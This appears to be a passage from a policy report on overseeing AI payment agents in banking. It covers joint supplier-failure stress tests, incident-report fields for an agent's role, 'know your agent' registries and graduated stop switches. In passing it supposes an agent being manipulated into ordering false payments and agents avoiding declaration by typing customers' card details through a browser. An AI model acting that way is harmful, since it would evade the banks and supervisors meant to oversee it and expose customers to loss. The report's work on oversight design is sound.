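Current exercises test banks mostly one at a time. In its 2024 cyber stress test, the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack on the databases of their core systems, and 28 of them had to carry out a recovery and provide evidence of it. EU law also requires the most important firms to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test covers only whether large banks have enough capital to survive a severe recession.

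A bank can pass a resilience test on its own and still fail when other banks are in trouble at the same time. In a hypothetical example, ten banks each plan to borrow £2 billion from the others if their incoming payments stop, and each has £800 million to lend. If only one bank is in trouble, the other nine can lend up to £7.2 billion, so it can borrow what it needs. A supervisor who tests the banks separately will therefore approve all ten plans. But if a shared supplier fails and five banks need help on the same day, they will need £10 billion, and the other five will have only £4 billion to lend.

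The Bank of England has come closest to a joint test. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it asked about fifty banks, insurers, funds and clearinghouses how they would respond to the same market shock, and compared their answers. Some firms had expected to borrow money that the banks did not intend to lend. The scenario was a fall in markets in which computers kept working and people made the decisions. The Bank's current simulations of herding, and Project Logos, cover AI agents in markets but not a simultaneous failure of payments.

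The missing safeguard is an exercise in which several banks lose a supplier while their agents, and everyone else's, react. Researchers already have many of the pieces. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated a supplier failure with real payment data, and Aldasoro and Desai have called for tests with several cash management agents. CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit includes a scenario in which a data processor fails for a country's five largest banks, though operators don't have to use it.

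Davidovic and Tourpe recommend testing agentic payment systems in supervised environments before firms release them widely. Testing one firm's agent alone would not show how different firms' agents behave together, so supervisors would need to include competitors' agents as well. Banks will be reluctant, because an agent's instructions reveal how the bank manages its money, and a list of shared suppliers would help an attacker choose a target. A central bank could run copies of the agents itself and publish only totals, but it would have to keep the copies up to date, since a test of last year's model is a poor guide to how this year's will behave.

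This gap ranks below human approval because the evidence that agents would fail together comes from simulations. The evidence that a supplier can cause banks to fail together is much stronger, and supervisors could run the supplier half of the test now.

### Incident reports that record an agent's role

Neither the EU's reporting template nor the FSB's FIRE format has a field for an AI agent's part in an incident. In 2025 the FSB found that many authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI-related weaknesses and had trouble collecting data, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). Davidovic and Tourpe propose that authorities collect agents' activity logs as well as incident reports, and build systems that raise an alert when agents behave abnormally.

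An incident report could include a narrow field asking whether an AI agent started, changed or approved an action that contributed to the incident, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as answers, and then asking for the name of the model. That wording would exclude a fraud filter that only scores payments. A high share of "unknown" answers would help supervisors decide whether to demand better records.

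If firms ticked "yes" in 50 of the 3,400 reports received in a year, the count would be too unreliable to show a trend. But someone could read those 50 descriptions in a few days instead of searching all 3,400 reports.

The field would cost little, but changing the EU template takes a new regulation, and firms would have to update their reporting software. FIRE is easier to change because adoption is voluntary, and the FSB's 2027 workshop would be a natural occasion to change it. Firms' answers would be much less useful if they did not keep logs of what their agents did. These logs contain customers' data and cost more to store and protect than a tick box.

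### Knowing which agent made a payment

Bank transfers have no common marker for payments that an agent starts, so a bank that receives a thousand unusual transfers cannot tell whether they came from a thousand people or one faulty program. Visa and Mastercard already register agents on their own networks, and AP2's mandates record what a customer permitted.

Davidovic and Tourpe want regulators to consider "know your agent" rules, modelled on the checks banks make on new customers. Each financial agent would have a verifiable identity linked to a company or other legal entity, and a bank would check both the agent and the authority its user had given it. They also suggest that payment networks build global registries that verify agents' identities, score their reputations and watch for fraud.

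If an update made one company's agent buy two million customers an unwanted item, banks could use a registered identity for payment agents to find the other purchases as soon as the first complaints came in. The identity would also help fraud controls, which look for human habits and misjudge software. But it would tell a bank only who runs the agent. If forty companies offered payment agents and thirty of them used the same underlying model, the registry would list forty different companies, although three-quarters of them could make the same mistake at the same time. To reveal that risk, the identity would also have to name the model, and it would need frequent updates because developers change models often.

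An agent that controls a web browser can also avoid the system by typing in a customer's card details just as the customer would. If banks run extra checks on declared agents, honest developers' payments will be slower than those of competitors who declare nothing. Banks could encourage developers to declare their agents by offering faster approval or better protection in disputes, but they would then bear more of the losses.

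A registry also affects competition. Whoever runs it can refuse entry, and a reputation score favours agents with a long record. Small developers might have to work through the large technology companies, which would make agents more alike. Agents still make few payments, so no bank has reported a serious loss that a marker would have prevented.

### Limits and stop switches

Individual firms can already stop an agent, payment companies can cap its payment attempts, and the operator of a payment system can disconnect a bank. But nobody can stop every agent built on one faulty model across all the banks that use it, partly because payments carry no marker that would identify those agents.

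Davidovic and Tourpe support stop switches because a payment becomes final before anyone can correct it. Algorithmic trading has had them for years. They point out that those switches rely on regulated firms and central control, while a payment agent may work across several platforms on behalf of someone else. Investors also keep their holdings during a half-hour trading halt and can usually wait, but wages, loans and margin calls still fall due when payments stop.

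Stopping a bank's treasury agent can therefore trap money. In the earlier example of five banks with £140 million between them, every payment is on time until 13:30. Bank D, which Bank E has just paid, then holds £70 million and owes Bank A £50 million at 14:00. If a supervisor halts all of D's outgoing payments, half the money in the system stays with D, and A ends the day with £10 million instead of £60 million. If A was counting on that money for the next morning, the halt causes a second problem overnight.

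The harm depends on what the switch turns off. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend graduated responses, which a bank and its regulator could set up.

| Step | What stops | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's attempts per minute | Retries and sudden bursts | Honest payments wait too |
| Require approval for new or unusual payments | Orders that look wrong | Staff may not keep up |
| Turn off the agent and release its queue by fixed rules | The agent's new decisions | False orders already in the queue go out |
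| Disconnect the bank | Everything the bank sends | Its money is trapped |

In the example, the third step would have been enough, because conventional software would have taken over D's queue and paid A at 14:00. That works only if the bank keeps the older software running and retains staff who can use it, which reduces the savings that led it to adopt an agent. If the agent had been manipulated into ordering false payments, releasing its queue would send them. To avoid either delaying the whole queue or sending the false payments, the bank would need to keep a record of which orders the agent had changed.

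Any switch is also a target, because an attacker who can trigger it can cause an outage without breaking the payment system. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed switch can become a single point of failure, and that one activation can set off others. They would spread control among several parties, with clear authority and a record of who did what. Spreading control makes an attack harder but also slows the response. If three banks and a central bank must agree before anyone can stop a model's agents, they will need at least a phone call, which would take longer than the 14 seconds in which the retry storm in the earlier example filled the system's spare capacity.

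Automatic limits on attempts are therefore a better investment than a master switch. They act at once, they can be set loosely enough not to affect normal payments, and no one has to decide in a hurry whether to use them. A central bank would still have to decide how to divide scarce capacity between agent companies and everyone else, and no authority has published a rule for that.
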